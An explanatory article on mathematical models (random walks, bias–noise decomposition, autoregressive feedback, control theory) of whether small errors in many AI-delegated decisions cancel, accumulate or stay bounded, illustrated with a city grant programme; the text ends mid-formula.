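# Do small AI errors accumulate, cancel or stay bounded? Mathematical models of many delegated decisions

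## What is delegated, what counts as an error, and what accumulates

A delegated decision is one that an AI system makes on behalf of a person, firm or public body (the principal) without the principal checking it first. Mathematical models describe what happens when the AI makes many such decisions and gets each one slightly wrong. The errors may cancel, they may add up in one direction, each may enlarge the next, or correction may hold them near a fixed level. The models come mostly from probability theory, forecasting and control engineering, and most are much older than the AI systems people now apply them to.

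Delegation in the full sense transfers authority, responsibility and accountability as well as work (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026, *Intelligent AI Delegation*). For the mathematics, the lack of a check matters most, because an error that the principal catches before it takes effect is not added to the total. A check may be missing because people who delegate work to a language model lack the time or expertise to review its changes (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026, *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*).

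Programming gives an idea of the numbers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do), while the AI made about 80% of the execution decisions (how to do it). One instruction set off around ten actions on average, and sometimes over a hundred. An AI classifier did the attributing, so the percentages are rough, and users may well look over the result afterwards. But some approve everything in advance: new users do so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Looking over the result may not help much with the errors that matter most, either. When Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, questioned 73 experienced users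 about the ways agents depart from what users expect, the failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. (The study collected perceptions of noticeability, which are weaker evidence than measured detection rates.)

Even an AI that means to help its principal can be expected to make small errors. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name "intent alignment". The definition concerns the AI's motive, so an AI can meet it and still make mistakes. For example, it may buy apples because it believes the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. It may also misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect. Approximate intent alignment is looser, requiring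 only that the AI mostly tries to do what its principal wants and mostly gets close.

Decisions that are each nearly right do not necessarily add up to a result that is nearly right. If no single error exceeds some small amount ε, the sum of n errors can still lie anywhere between −nε and +nε, and n may run to millions. When an AI's mistakes feed into its later decisions, individual errors may also exceed ε. Whether small errors accumulate bears on a larger dispute over whether incremental AI progress could erode human influence over society, even without coordinated power-seeking by AIs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that it could, while *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios.

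### Error, noise and bias

Suppose a city lets an AI set the amounts of many small grants to groups such as sports clubs and choirs. The per-decision error is the AI's award minus the amount the council would have set on reflection. If the council would have set €5,000, an award of €5,400 has an error of +€400, and an award of €4,600 has an error of −€400. The errors keep their signs so that overpayments and underpayments can cancel when they are added up.

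The words "on reflection" are there because actual human decisions are a poor standard. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-author Olivier Sibony, Sibony describes an investment firm that gave all its analysts the same data on the same company. On average, any two of their valuations differed by 44%. Even a perfect AI would look erratic if it were measured against whichever official was on duty. The decision a person would reach on reflection is a better standard, but nobody can observe it directly, and Christiano concedes that "what H wants" (H being the operator) is even more problematic than "trying".

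Over many grants the error splits into two parts, bias and noise. Bias, written b, is the average error per decision. Noise is the part that varies randomly around zero, and its standard deviation, σ, measures its typical size. Kahneman makes much the same distinction in the interview. Bias in this sense doesn't imply prejudice, though prejudice could produce it. In the city's case σ is €1,000 and b is €10, so a typical award is off by about €1,000 in either direction, and awards are €10 too high on average. That €10 is too small to notice in a handful of awards.

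A small average bias can also hide larger biases in opposite directions. If the AI gives sports clubs €100 too much per grant and theatre groups €80 too little, and both receive the same number of grants, the average bias is again €10.

Sibony says that algorithms eliminate noise because the machine returns the same judgment every time, though he adds that they may introduce systematic bias. By noise he means disagreement over the same case. Noise across decisions is broader, because a consistent rule can still award too much to one club and too little to the next.

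How much the noise cancels depends on whether the errors are independent. If the AI misreads a common phrase on the application form, every application containing that phrase goes wrong in the same direction, so the errors are correlated. The correlation, written ρ, is 0 when the errors have no linear relationship and 1 when they have a perfect positive one. Errors can be correlated across one model's decisions or between different models.

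### Level, total and harm

Someone who asks whether errors accumulate may be asking about their level, their total or their harm. The level is how far off current decisions are. The total is the sum of all signed errors so far. Harm is the damage the errors do. The city treasurer worries about the total, while the choir that applied for a grant worries about the error in its own award.

When a million grants are decided separately with independent noise, the level of error doesn't change, since the millionth award is off by about as much as the first. The total error does grow. Bias contributes €10 million, and noise, which mostly cancels, typically shifts that figure by about €1 million in either direction. Harm depends on what counts as damage. If every euro of error does equal damage in either direction, and the noise follows a bell curve, the average miss is about €800 and the total damage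 is roughly €800 million. The harms don't cancel, because giving the rowing club a thousand euros too much does nothing for the choir that got a thousand too little.

LSE's *Book Review* (2022) of *Noise*, the book Kahneman and Sibony wrote with Cass Sunstein, says that noise "doesn’t cancel itself out". This is true of the harm errors cause but misleading about their signed total, in which independent errors largely cancel.

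The relative importance of noise and bias also depends on the quantity being measured. If damage grows with the square of the error, so that an error twice as large does four times the harm, the average damage per grant is σ² + b², or 1,000,000 + 100. Removing the bias would reduce that damage by only about a ten-thousandth, but it would bring the expected total error from €10 million down to zero. The ten-euro bias is therefore negligible for the applicants, even though it accounts for nearly all of the total error the treasurer faces.

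A bounded level can therefore produce a total that grows without limit. If auditors hold the average error at €10, the total still grows by €10 with each grant. Conversely, a treasurer who trims upcoming awards whenever spending runs over can keep the total near zero while every applicant still receives the wrong amount.

### One equation for every pattern

A single equation contains all the patterns:

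x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b + e(t)

Here t counts decisions, x(t) is the present error and x(t+1) is the error one decision later. The feedback factor a is the share of the present error that carries over into the next decision. Each step also adds the bias b and noise e(t), which has mean zero and standard deviation σ and is independent of the earlier noise. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive model, and MATILDA's *Autoregressive models* also explains the coefficient as carry-over from one occasion to the next.

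Carry-over would arise in the city if the AI looked at a club's last award when setting the new one. If the club got €400 too much last time, and €360 of that excess survives into the new award before any new errors are added, then a is 0.9. The correction strength, k = 1 − a, is the share of the present error that each step removes, here a tenth. Carry-over can also run from one AI to another. Tomašev and colleagues, in their paper on delegation, warn that subtle mismatches of intent can spread down a chain in which one agent delegates to a second, which delegates to a third.

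The x in the equation can stand for the level or the total, and the reader needs to know which each time. When grants don't affect one another, the error in each is b + e(t), which is the equation with a = 0. Their running total follows the equation with a = 1, because each new error is added to the full previous total. A level can also have a = 1, if the AI starts each grant from the previous one and nobody corrects the error.

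| Pattern | Condition | Growth over n decisions | In euros, with σ = €1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | a = 1, b = 0 | typical size σ√n | about €1 million after a million grants |
| Linear drift | a = 1, b not 0 | average b·n | with b = €10, €10 million after a million grants |
| Mean reversion | a between −1 and 1 | no lasting growth; settles around b/(1 − a) | with a = 0.9 and b = €10, around €100, give or take about €2,300 |
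| Runaway growth | a above 1 | geometric, in proportion to aⁿ | with a = 1.01, an existing error doubles about every 70 grants |

Most of this is standard. The textbook chapter *8.3 Autoregressive models* lists the random walk and the random walk with drift as special cases, and notes that a negative coefficient makes the series swing between positive and negative values. For the city, that would mean overcorrection, with each award erring in the opposite direction to the last. Another textbook chapter, *Chapter 8 Autocorrelations and Autoregressive Models*, restricts the coefficient to values between −1 and 1 so that the series is stationary, meaning roughly that its average and spread stay the same over time. That restriction makes sense for forecasting, but the excluded cases matter for delegated decisions because in those cases the error keeps growing.

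The expression b/(1 − a) in the table is the steady offset, the average error that remains when a constant bias is only partly corrected. With a = 0.9, a bias of €10 leads to a steady offset of €100. Mean reversion therefore keeps the error stable but not necessarily small. If x is the level, the total then grows by about €100 per grant. "Bounded" is also a loose term here, because unusually large noise can still push the error far from the offset before correction brings it back.

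Very small differences in a determine which of these outcomes occurs. If the error starts at zero and b = €10, the average error after ten decisions is about €96 when a is 0.99, €100 when a is 1, and €105 when a is 1.01. Noise of €1,000 would hide these differences. After a thousand decisions, the averages are about €1,000, €10,000 and €21 million.

### What the equation leaves out

The error x is one number in one unit. Euros work well enough until the council also cares whether poorer districts get their share, or whether applicants can understand why they were turned down. Mathematicians can replace x with a list of numbers and a with a table of coefficients, which lets an error of one kind affect errors of another. Someone still has to choose the scales, and some values may not be measurable on any scale. Tomašev and colleagues list subjectivity, the degree to which success is a matter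 of preference rather than objective fact, as one characteristic of a task. Their example of a highly subjective task is designing a compelling logo, where it is unclear what a signed error would be.

The equation also measures error from a fixed point, but the council's considered view can change. If an election brings in members who want something quite different, the error jumps even though the AI is behaving as it always did. A more awkward problem arises if the council gradually comes to find the AI's awards normal, because x then falls towards zero even though the awards haven't changed. The equation can't be used to tell whether the council has learned something or has got used to the mistakes.

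Finally, x can always return to zero, so it does not capture irreversible outcomes. A theatre group that closed for lack of a grant does not reopen when next year's awards are accurate. Tomašev and colleagues also list reversibility as a task characteristic, contrasting drafting an email with sending one. When an outcome is irreversible, the average error matters less than whether the error ever crosses a certain threshold. The useful quantity is then the hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. With a constant hazard of one in 10,000 per decision, the chance of getting through 10,000 decisions without a failure is only about 37%.

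## Random errors and constant bias when each decision stands alone

In the simplest case, the city's grants don't affect one another, so each award is off by the €10 bias plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of €1,000. Over many awards, the total bias grows in proportion to the number of awards, while the typical size of the total random error grows with the square root of that number.

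### The square-root law for noise

Suppose there is no bias and every award is either €1,000 too high or €1,000 too low, with equal chances. Two awards have four equally likely outcomes: the total error is +€2,000 if both are too high, −€2,000 if both are too low, and zero in the two cases where one is too high and the other too low. The squares of these totals are 4 million, 4 million, zero and zero, which average 2 million, or twice the square of a single error. With n awards, the average squared total is n times the square of a single error.

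The same result holds for errors with any distribution, provided the variance (σ²) is finite. Squaring the sum of n errors produces n squares, such as e₁², and cross-products, such as e₁e₂. When the errors are independent and have mean zero, every cross-product averages zero. That leaves the n squares, which average σ² each. The variance of the total is therefore nσ², and its standard deviation is σ√n. Dividing the total by n gives the average error, whose standard deviation is σ/√n.

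In the city's case, noise typically moves the total by about €10,000 after 100 grants and €1 million after a million grants, while the typical size of the average error falls from €100 to €1. Random errors therefore "average out" per grant, even though the total error typically grows. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of the total approaches a bell curve as grants accumulate, even if the individual errors do not follow one. The total then lies within one standard deviation of its mean about 68% of the time, and within two about 95% of the time.

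Nothing in this process pulls the total back to zero. If chance has produced €300,000 of overpayments, the next thousand awards are no more likely to be too low than too high. Further awards only make the €300,000 smaller relative to the number of grants. A random walk (the running total of such errors) can stay on one side of zero for a very long time. By the arcsine law, a long walk has about a 41% chance of spending at least nine-tenths of its time on the same side. A treasurer whose running total shows overspending almost all year may therefore be seeing the effect of chance alone.

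### When bias overtakes noise

Constant bias is simpler, since n awards that are each €10 too high on average add up to b·n. The bias and the typical noise are equal when b·n = σ√n. Dividing both sides by b√n gives √n = σ/b, so the crossover comes at

n* = (σ/b)²

decisions. With σ = €1,000 and b = €10, that is 100², or 10,000 grants.

| Grants | Total from bias | Typical total from noise | Chance that the city has overpaid overall |
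|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10 | €1,000 | 50.4% |
| 100 | €1,000 | €10,000 | 54% |
| 10,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | €10 million | €1 million | practically 100% |

(The last column assumes that the noise follows a bell curve.)

The bias barely shifts the odds on a single grant. After a million grants, the accumulated bias is ten times the typical total noise, so the noise will almost certainly not hide it. Even an auditor who knew the right amount for every grant would have to check about 40,000 of them before an average error of €10 was two standard errors above zero, and by then the bias would have cost the city €400,000.

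The crossover depends on the square of σ/b, so it is very sensitive to both numbers. If the bias were €1, the total bias would match the noise after a million grants, and if it were €100, after only 100. Making the AI more consistent also makes the crossover come earlier. If σ fell to €100 and the bias stayed at €10, the crossover would come after 100 grants instead of 10,000. The more consistent AI is still better, since it has less noise and the same bias. But almost all of its total error soon comes from bias, which processing more grants does not reduce.

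Biases that offset each other in the overall average can still overtake the noise within each group. If sports clubs get €100 too much per grant and theatre groups €80 too little, the bias overtakes the noise after about 100 grants to sports clubs and about 160 to theatre groups. Theatre groups as a whole are therefore fairly sure to have received too little long before the city's overall accounts show any bias.

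### Correlated errors

The square-root law depends on the cross-products averaging zero, which they don't do if errors tend to go the same way. Suppose that every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. Each cross-product then averages ρσ², and there are n(n − 1) of them, counting e₁e₂ and e₂e₁ separately. Adding them to the n squares and dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

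σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

As n grows, the first term vanishes and the second approaches ρσ². The variance of the average error never falls below ρσ², however many decisions the AI makes, and the typical size of the total error grows in proportion to n instead of √n.

A correlation of 0.01 is too weak to see in a plot of pairs of errors. With that correlation, however, the city's average error after a million grants would typically be about €100, compared with €1 if the errors were independent. The total would typically be off by about €100 million, ten times the total from the €10 bias.

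Survey statisticians have long dealt with this problem, because people who live in the same place tend to resemble one another. They call the factor 1 + (n − 1)ρ the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the equivalent number of independent observations, which never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.01, a hundred grants are as informative as about 50 independent ones, ten thousand as 99, and a million as just under 100.

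The assumption that every error correlates with every other is a strong one. Suppose the AI misreads a phrase that appears only in batches of 50 applications, and that errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a batch and none between batches. The design effect is then 1 + 49 × 0.5, or 25.5, so the standard deviation of the total error is about five times what it would be with independent errors. It still grows with √n, reaching about €5 million after a million grants. Averaging fails altogether only when a shared cause affects a fixed share of all decisions, however many there are.

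The same formula applies to the average of several judges' assessments of one case. Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) reproduces a conversation in which Kahneman expects that having 12 underwriters assess the same risk would eliminate the noise and leave only the bias. But even with independent errors, 1/√12 of the noise, about 29%, would remain. Kahneman adds that Google has at least four people assess each job candidate independently, which cuts the standard deviation of error by at least a factor of two. For four equally noisy assessors with independent errors, the factor is exactly two, and any positive correlation lowers it, to about 1.45 at ρ = 0.3.

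Independence is also easy to lose. Sibony, in the interview with McKinsey Quarterly, imagines a meeting in which the boss gives her inflation forecast first and everyone else gradually converges on it. Consulting the same mind twice helps even less than consulting colleagues. Shalin Hai-Jew's 2023 review of *Noise* quotes an estimate by the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler that asking yourself a question again brings about a tenth of the gain from asking someone else. A city that runs each application through the same AI several times may be similarly disappointed, since every run draws on the same training. (How strongly the errors of different AI models correlate is an empirical matter, which experiments have measured.)

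### One model or many

A correlation of 0.01 can arise simply because, among the many AI models the city could buy, some lean slightly generous and others slightly stingy. Suppose these leanings average zero across the models, with a standard deviation of €100, and the rest of the €1,000 of noise varies from grant to grant. Someone who compares how different models treat the same application will see the leanings as part of the random scatter.

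But the city buys one model, and that model's leaning is a bias because it is the same in every award. The buyer doesn't know beforehand which direction it will take. A typical model would put the total out by €100 million after a million grants, so the city with a bias of only €10 had a smaller bias than is typical. If 50 models with independent leanings handled 20,000 grants each, the leanings would partly cancel, and the total would typically be out by about €14 million.

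Kahneman makes a related point about judges in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Beyond cognitive biases* (2021). Each judge has a different bias, and these differences show up as noise across the court system. In *Noise*, Sibony and Sunstein cite a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. They call differences in overall severity "level noise", differences in how judges respond to particular kinds of case "pattern noise", and one judge's variation between good and bad days "occasion noise". If a single judge heard every case, level noise would disappear from the statistics, but her severity would still affect every defendant, and any particular dislike of fraud would affect the sentence of everyone convicted of it.

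Similarly, when one AI replaces a department of officials, the awards become more uniform, and the AI's bias replaces many biases that used to offset one another. How bad this is depends on where the AI's bias comes from. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, suggests that an algorithm trained on the judgments of many experts in effect predicts their average. In that case, much of the cancelling has already happened in training, which is an advantage over copying one official chosen at random. The biases that the experts shared remain, along with any that training added.

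The city would also have difficulty detecting this bias from the inside. Kahneman and Greenberg compare the problem to looking at the back of a shooting target, where the holes are visible but the bullseye isn't. An observer can measure the scatter, and so the noise, but not the bias. A model whose shots all went through one hole would therefore look excellent from behind even if it were biased.

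### Harms that don't offset each other

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue in their book that errors of judgment should not be allowed to cancel as they do in the treasurer's accounts. Their argument rests on what they call the error equation, which Kahneman explained to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*. It puts the average squared error at σ² + b², the same sum as in the earlier case of damage that grows with the square of the error. Squaring removes the signs, so nothing cancels, and over n decisions without bias the squared errors add up to nσ² on average. This is also the variance of the total. The treasurer takes its square root to find how far off the accounts typically are, but if harm is measured in squared errors, the whole nσ² counts, so ten times as many grants do ten times as much harm on average.

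Squaring is a choice, of course, and the more persuasive part of the case is an example in which errors in both directions cost money. In Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, Kahneman describes an insurance company whose executives expected two underwriters' quotes for the same customer to differ by around 10%. The measured figure was 55%. If a quote is too high, a competitor gets the business, and if it is too low, the company leaves money on the table and may not cover its losses. Asked to estimate what such mistakes cost overall, people at the company put the figure in the billions of dollars. (That was their own estimate, and Kahneman doesn't say how they reached it.)

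In the insurance case, noise also turns into bias. Customers with inflated quotes go elsewhere, so the company can't use their extra premiums to make up for the premiums that are too low. If the noise has a standard deviation of €1,000 and customers accept only quotes below the correct price, the accepted quotes are on average about €800 too low, even though the underwriters have no bias.

The same could happen to the city. Clubs are likely to appeal if they get too little and keep quiet if they get too much. If the council corrects every underpayment and never hears about the overpayments, random errors of €1,000 with no initial bias become an average overpayment of about €400 per grant. The appeals procedure alone creates this bias, which is forty times the one the treasurer was worried about.

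*Signal failure*, Prospect's critical review of the book, replies that the book's own qualifications undercut its argument. The book concedes that the error equation doesn't apply to evaluative judgments, because these have no true value to measure error from. The review suggests that criminal sentencing, one of the book's main examples, may be exactly this kind of judgment. The book also concedes that overestimates and underestimates rarely do equal harm. Underestimating how much weight a lift will carry is costly for its manufacturer, but overestimating it would be catastrophic. The review concludes that making everyone converge on one price could be a mistake, because that price may be wrong, and that a spread of prices may be the lesser evil.

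The first objection is serious for any use of these models. With grants, the true value is in principle the amount the council would set on reflection, but a council that reflected might accept any amount from €4,000 to €6,000. Noise within that range would then not be error.

The point about asymmetry is a less serious objection. If each euro too much does harm c and each euro too little does harm d, bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ causes an average harm of about 0.4σ(c + d) per decision. This is positive as long as both kinds of error do harm, however unequal they are. Asymmetry does make the book's equation fail in another way, because a small deliberate bias in the safer direction can reduce the harm. Lift manufacturers build in a safety margin for this reason, but the margin would count as error in the equation.

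The effect of convergence depends on what people converge on. If all the underwriters move to their average price, the average error stays the same and the scatter disappears. If they all move to one underwriter's price, or one model's, the company replaces the scatter with a bias that could make its prices too high or too low. The concern in Prospect about a price that might put the company out of business applies much more strongly to the second case.

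Errors can also cancel for a single applicant, but only if it applies repeatedly, because an applicant with one award has no others to offset the error. A choir that applies every year for 25 years will typically receive an average award within about €200 of the right amount. If it can save in good years and borrow in bad ones, the random errors do it little harm.

### When one error outweighs all the others

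The central limit theorem needs a finite variance and enough decisions for the rare errors to show up. Suppose that, on average, once in a million grants the AI adds three zeros to a €5,000 award, so the city pays out €5 million. That one error is about five times the typical combined noise from all the other grants. Including such errors, the true σ is about €5,100, but an auditor who checks a thousand grants will almost certainly miss them and report €1,000.

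Some errors follow a power law, in which the chance that an error exceeds some size x falls in proportion to x^(−α). A larger exponent α makes large errors rarer. The largest of n errors grows roughly like n^(1/α). When α is above 2, the variance is finite, the largest error grows more slowly than √n, and the total eventually follows the usual √n law. When α is below 2, the variance is infinite, the largest error grows faster than √n, and the total is about as big as its few largest terms.

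For example, suppose α is 1.5 and errors are at least €100 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Half of the awards are then off by less than about €160, which looks much better than the original AI. But the largest error among a million grants is likely to be around €1 million. At α = 1 or below, averaging doesn't help even in the long run, because the average of a million errors varies at least as much as a single error.

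The standard reply is that real decisions have limits. If the city's payment system rejects any award above €20,000, the slip with the zeros only causes a delay. A cap on the size of each error guarantees a finite variance, so independent errors without bias follow the square-root law. This is a good reason to limit what an AI can spend or change in a single step. But a cap on one quantity doesn't limit other kinds of harm. A letter awarding a €500 grant could do enormous damage if it disclosed the address of a women's refuge.

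### Barriers and losses that are permanent

The last difficulty arises even when errors are small, independent and unbiased. Their running total is a random walk, which will cross any fixed barrier with probability one if it continues indefinitely. In the gambler's ruin problem, for example, someone with limited money who keeps playing a fair game against a bank with unlimited money eventually goes broke.

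Let the city hold a reserve of €200,000, which is 200 times σ, and let it have to stop the programme if total overpayments ever use up that reserve. The chance of this follows from an argument called the reflection principle. Consider all the walks that have touched the barrier by step n. From the moment it touches, each walk is as likely to go up as down, so every path that ends above the barrier has a mirror image that ends equally far below. About half of the walks that touched the barrier therefore end above it. Turned round, this means that the chance of having touched the barrier is about twice the chance of ending above it:

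P(barrier touched within n steps) ≈ 2 × P(total after n steps is above the barrier)

After 10,000 grants the typical noise is €100,000, so the barrier is two standard deviations away. The chance of ending above it is about 2.3%, and the chance of having touched it at some point is about 4.6%. After a million grants the typical noise is €1 million, so the barrier is only a fifth of a standard deviation away and the chance of having touched it is about 84%.

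If a loss is permanent, later errors that would have cancelled it don't help. In some walks, a million errors add up to exactly zero, so the final total suggests perfect cancellation. By the same mirror argument, about 92% of these walks touched the €200,000 barrier at some point, which would have closed the programme before the end.

An unbiased random walk is certain to reach a barrier on one side eventually, but the average time it takes is infinite because some walks move far in the other direction first. A city that makes 500 grants a year needs twenty years to reach 10,000, and may reasonably accept a 4.6% risk of exhausting its reserve over that time. The same reserve is far too small for an AI that makes a million decisions a month. Keeping the risk at 4.6% over a million grants would require a reserve of €2 million, which is ten times as much for a hundred times as many grants. Large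 programmes therefore still benefit from pooling their errors, as long as their reserves grow accordingly.

An upward bias of €10 per grant raises the chance of hitting the €200,000 barrier within 10,000 grants from 4.6% to about 23%. If the AI instead deliberately reduces each award by €10, the chance that overpayments ever use up the reserve, however many grants follow, falls from certainty to about 1.8%. Correcting past errors can also keep the total away from the barrier, but it makes each decision depend on earlier ones, which a fixed reduction does not. However, after a million grants with this reduction, the clubs and choirs have received about €10 million less than the council would have wanted.

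## Errors that feed back: growth, mean reversion and stability

The laws for independent awards no longer apply when each award serves as a precedent for the next. The error then follows x(t+1) = a·x(t) + b + e(t), and the outcome depends mainly on a, the share of the previous error that carries over.

### Solving the equation

Applying the equation three times to a starting error x(0) gives:

x(1) = a·x(0) + b + e(0)

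x(2) = a²·x(0) + (1 + a)·b + a·e(0) + e(1)

x(3) = a³·x(0) + (1 + a + a²)·b + a²·e(0) + a·e(1) + e(2)

After t awards, the starting error has been multiplied by aᵗ. The bias has added up to b(1 + a + a² + … + aᵗ⁻¹), a geometric series that equals b(1 − aᵗ)/(1 − a) unless a is 1. The most recent noise term counts in full, the one before it is multiplied by a, the one before that by a², and so on back to the first.

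If a lies between −1 and 1, aᵗ shrinks towards zero, so the starting error fades and the average error settles at b/(1 − a). Because the noise terms are independent, their variances add up to σ²(1 + a² + a⁴ + …), which equals σ²/(1 − a²). With a = 0.9, these formulas give the city's steady offset of €100 and a standard deviation of about €2,290. The average error gets 65% of the way to the offset in ten awards and 90% in 22.

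For a €5,000 grant, €2,290 is a lot, and the error grows as a approaches 1. At a = 0.99, the average error is €1,000 and the standard deviation is about €7,100. The error is still mathematically bounded, but the awards would be useless.

Precedent also makes single mistakes more expensive. An overpayment of €400 adds €360 to the next award, €324 to the one after that, and eventually €4,000 to the city's total spending. Feedback with a = 0.9 therefore multiplies the effects of both bias and noise on the total by ten. After a million grants, the bias has cost about €100 million instead of €10 million, and noise typically moves the total by €10 million instead of €1 million. The total keeps growing because the level of error, though bounded, settles away from zero. The bias still overtakes the noise after about 10,000 awards, since feedback enlarges both equally.

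The continuous-time version of this model is the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which physicists first used for the velocity of a particle slowed by friction and jostled by molecules. *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) fits a step-by-step equation of the same kind to language models' drift from a user's goal during a conversation. The continuous version leaves out overcorrection (a below zero), because friction can slow a particle but cannot reverse its direction. In the step-by-step version, the swings caused by overcorrection die out if a is −0.5 and grow if a is −1.2.

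### When the feedback factor exceeds one

The solution also holds for a above 1, but aᵗ then grows without limit, so both the average error and its spread grow geometrically. Bias isn't necessary, because any random error is enough to start the growth even when b = 0.

With a = 1.01, the equation gives an average error of €21 million after 1,000 awards. No city would overpay a €5,000 grant by that much, so the equation must stop applying long before then. If the payment system rejects awards above €20,000, the typical random error reaches a comparable size after about 110 awards. Errors in the other direction reach a limit even sooner, because an award can't fall below zero. The equation predicts that small errors will grow, and roughly how fast, but not where they will end up.

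Runaway growth also makes the outcome depend more on early luck. With independent awards the bias eventually outweighs the noise, but with a = 1.01 the noise contributes about seven times as much as the bias to the eventual error, however long the process runs. The first hundred awards account for about 86% of the noise's contribution, because their errors have the longest time to grow. The AI's slight generosity gives the error only a 56% chance of growing upwards. In the other 44% of cases the awards shrink towards nothing, even though an investigator who tested the AI for a stingy bias would find a generous one.

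### Several linked errors

Decisions usually have more than one kind of error, and one kind can affect another. Suppose sports clubs and theatre groups share a budget, so overspending on one leaves less for the other. Each sector's next error is 0.8 times its present error minus 0.3 times the other sector's present error.

If both sectors receive €100 too much, both errors fall to €50 at the next step. But if the sports clubs receive €100 too much and the theatre groups €100 too little, the errors become +€110 and −€110, and the gap keeps growing by 10% per step. A treasurer who watches only total spending sees errors that halve at each step. An auditor who knows only the figure of 0.8 would expect the errors in both sectors to shrink.

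The factors 0.5 and 1.1 are this system's eigenvalues, the numbers by which one step multiplies particular combinations of errors. Eigenvalues can also be complex numbers, which correspond to errors that swing back and forth. A system is stable if every eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1, so a single growing combination makes it unstable.

Eigenvalues describe the long run, and errors in a stable system can grow a lot before they shrink. Suppose the AI also keeps an estimate of club membership, and each member it overcounts adds €5 to the error in the next award. Both errors would otherwise shrink by a tenth per step, so both eigenvalues are 0.9. An initial overestimate of 100 members still raises the award error to about €1,900 after nine or ten steps, before it fades. Eventual stability is of limited use if an overpayment of that size can't be recovered.

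Many systems are too complicated to solve like this. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov found a way to prove stability without solving them. His method is to find an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. A marble rolling around a bowl with friction keeps losing energy, so we know it will come to rest at the bottom without calculating its path. For a single award error without bias or noise, x² is such a quantity, because each step multiplies it by a², which is less than 1 when a lies between −1 and 1.

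With noise, x² can't fall at every step. Its average after one step is a²x² + σ², which is lower than x² only if x² is above σ²/(1 − a²). That threshold is the long-run variance, so errors larger than usual tend to shrink and errors smaller than usual tend to grow. In practice, the hard part is finding a suitable quantity to use in place of x², and failing to find one doesn't show that a system is unstable.

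### Partial correction leaves an offset

Suppose that each error would normally carry over in full, but a council hires an auditor who removes a share k of the current error at each step. The feedback factor is then a = 1 − k, and the steady offset b/(1 − a) becomes b/k.

If she removes a tenth of the error each time, the offset is €100, because the AI adds €10 of bias to each award and the error grows until a tenth of it equals €10. Removing half the error reduces the offset to €20, and removing all of it leaves the €10 that the AI adds each time. Control engineers call this proportional correction. Åström and Murray (2020) show the same effect in their standard textbook, *Feedback Systems*, using a simulated system where correction strengths of 1, 2 and 5 leave 50%, 33% and 17% of the error. Stronger correction also makes their system oscillate more, and at a strength of 8 it becomes unstable.

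The remedy, which engineers call integral action, is to respond to the accumulated error as well as the present one. Suppose the auditor keeps a running total of all past errors and deducts a hundredth of it from each new award, in addition to her usual tenth of the present error. While awards are too high on average, the total rises and so does the deduction. The total stops rising at €1,000, because a hundredth of that is €10, which cancels the bias and makes the average error zero.

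Åström and Murray prove this by noting that if the error and the correction both settle down, the running total must have stopped changing, which is possible only if the error is zero. The proof holds for nonlinear systems and for biases of unknown size, but it assumes that the system settles, which integral action can itself prevent. In the city's case, the deduction must stay below a tenth of the running total, or the awards will swing between too high and too low by growing amounts.

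Adding integral action helps the treasurer much more than the applicants. With proportional correction alone, the total error after a million grants is about €100 million, give or take €10 million. With integral action, it stays around €1,000, give or take about €24,000, however many grants the AI makes. Applicants no longer receive €100 too much on average, but the standard deviation of their awards rises slightly, from €2,290 to about €2,420, because each award now also corrects for errors in earlier ones.

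The AI itself is no better than before. MIT's *Matrix PID* (2025), a lecture on step-by-step control, describes a vehicle that a steady wind pushes sideways. Integral action brings the vehicle back to its line, but it has to keep pointing slightly into the wind to stay there. Similarly, the auditor has to keep deducting €10, and the bias would return if she stopped.

Integral action also works less well when the bias keeps growing. If the bias rises by one cent per award, the running total has to keep rising too, which requires a steady error of €1. If the bias rises by €1 per award, the steady error is €100, as large as the error that integral action was supposed to remove.

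### Correcting towards the wrong target

So far the auditor has known the true error. Suppose instead that she believes the right amount for every grant is €200 higher than it really is. She then sees a correct award as €200 too low and raises it. Write m for the bias in her measurement, here −€200. If she corrects a share k of what she measures, the average error settles at

b/k − m

The correction strength appears only in the first term. The awards end up €300 too high if she removes a tenth of the measured error, €220 too high if she removes half, and €210 too high if she removes all of it. With integral action the error settles at exactly €200, and the average error in her records is zero. Her records are then evidence that the correction works, but not that the awards are right.

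If the auditor is another AI that misreads the same phrase in the same way, it measures an error of zero and corrects nothing, so errors carry over as they would without an auditor.

Random measurement errors are less serious, but the larger they are, the less of the measured error the auditor should correct. Suppose her measurements are unbiased but have a standard deviation of €3,000, three times the AI's own noise. If she removes the whole measured error each time, she mostly adds her own noise to the awards, and their standard deviation is about €3,160. If she removes only a tenth, it falls to about €2,400. The best share to remove is about 28%, which lowers the standard deviation to about €1,880.

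### Correcting too late

Audits also take time. If the auditor's information is d awards old, her correction is a share k of an error that may have changed or disappeared since. Without bias and noise, the equation is

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t − d)

Suppose she removes the whole error, but one award late. If two awards in a row have been €100 too high, the next one is right. She then corrects for the second high award, so the one after that is €100 too low. The errors run 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0 and then repeat forever. Without the delay, the same correction would have removed the error in one step.

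The exact condition for stability is that k is above zero and below

2·sin(π/(2(2d + 1)))

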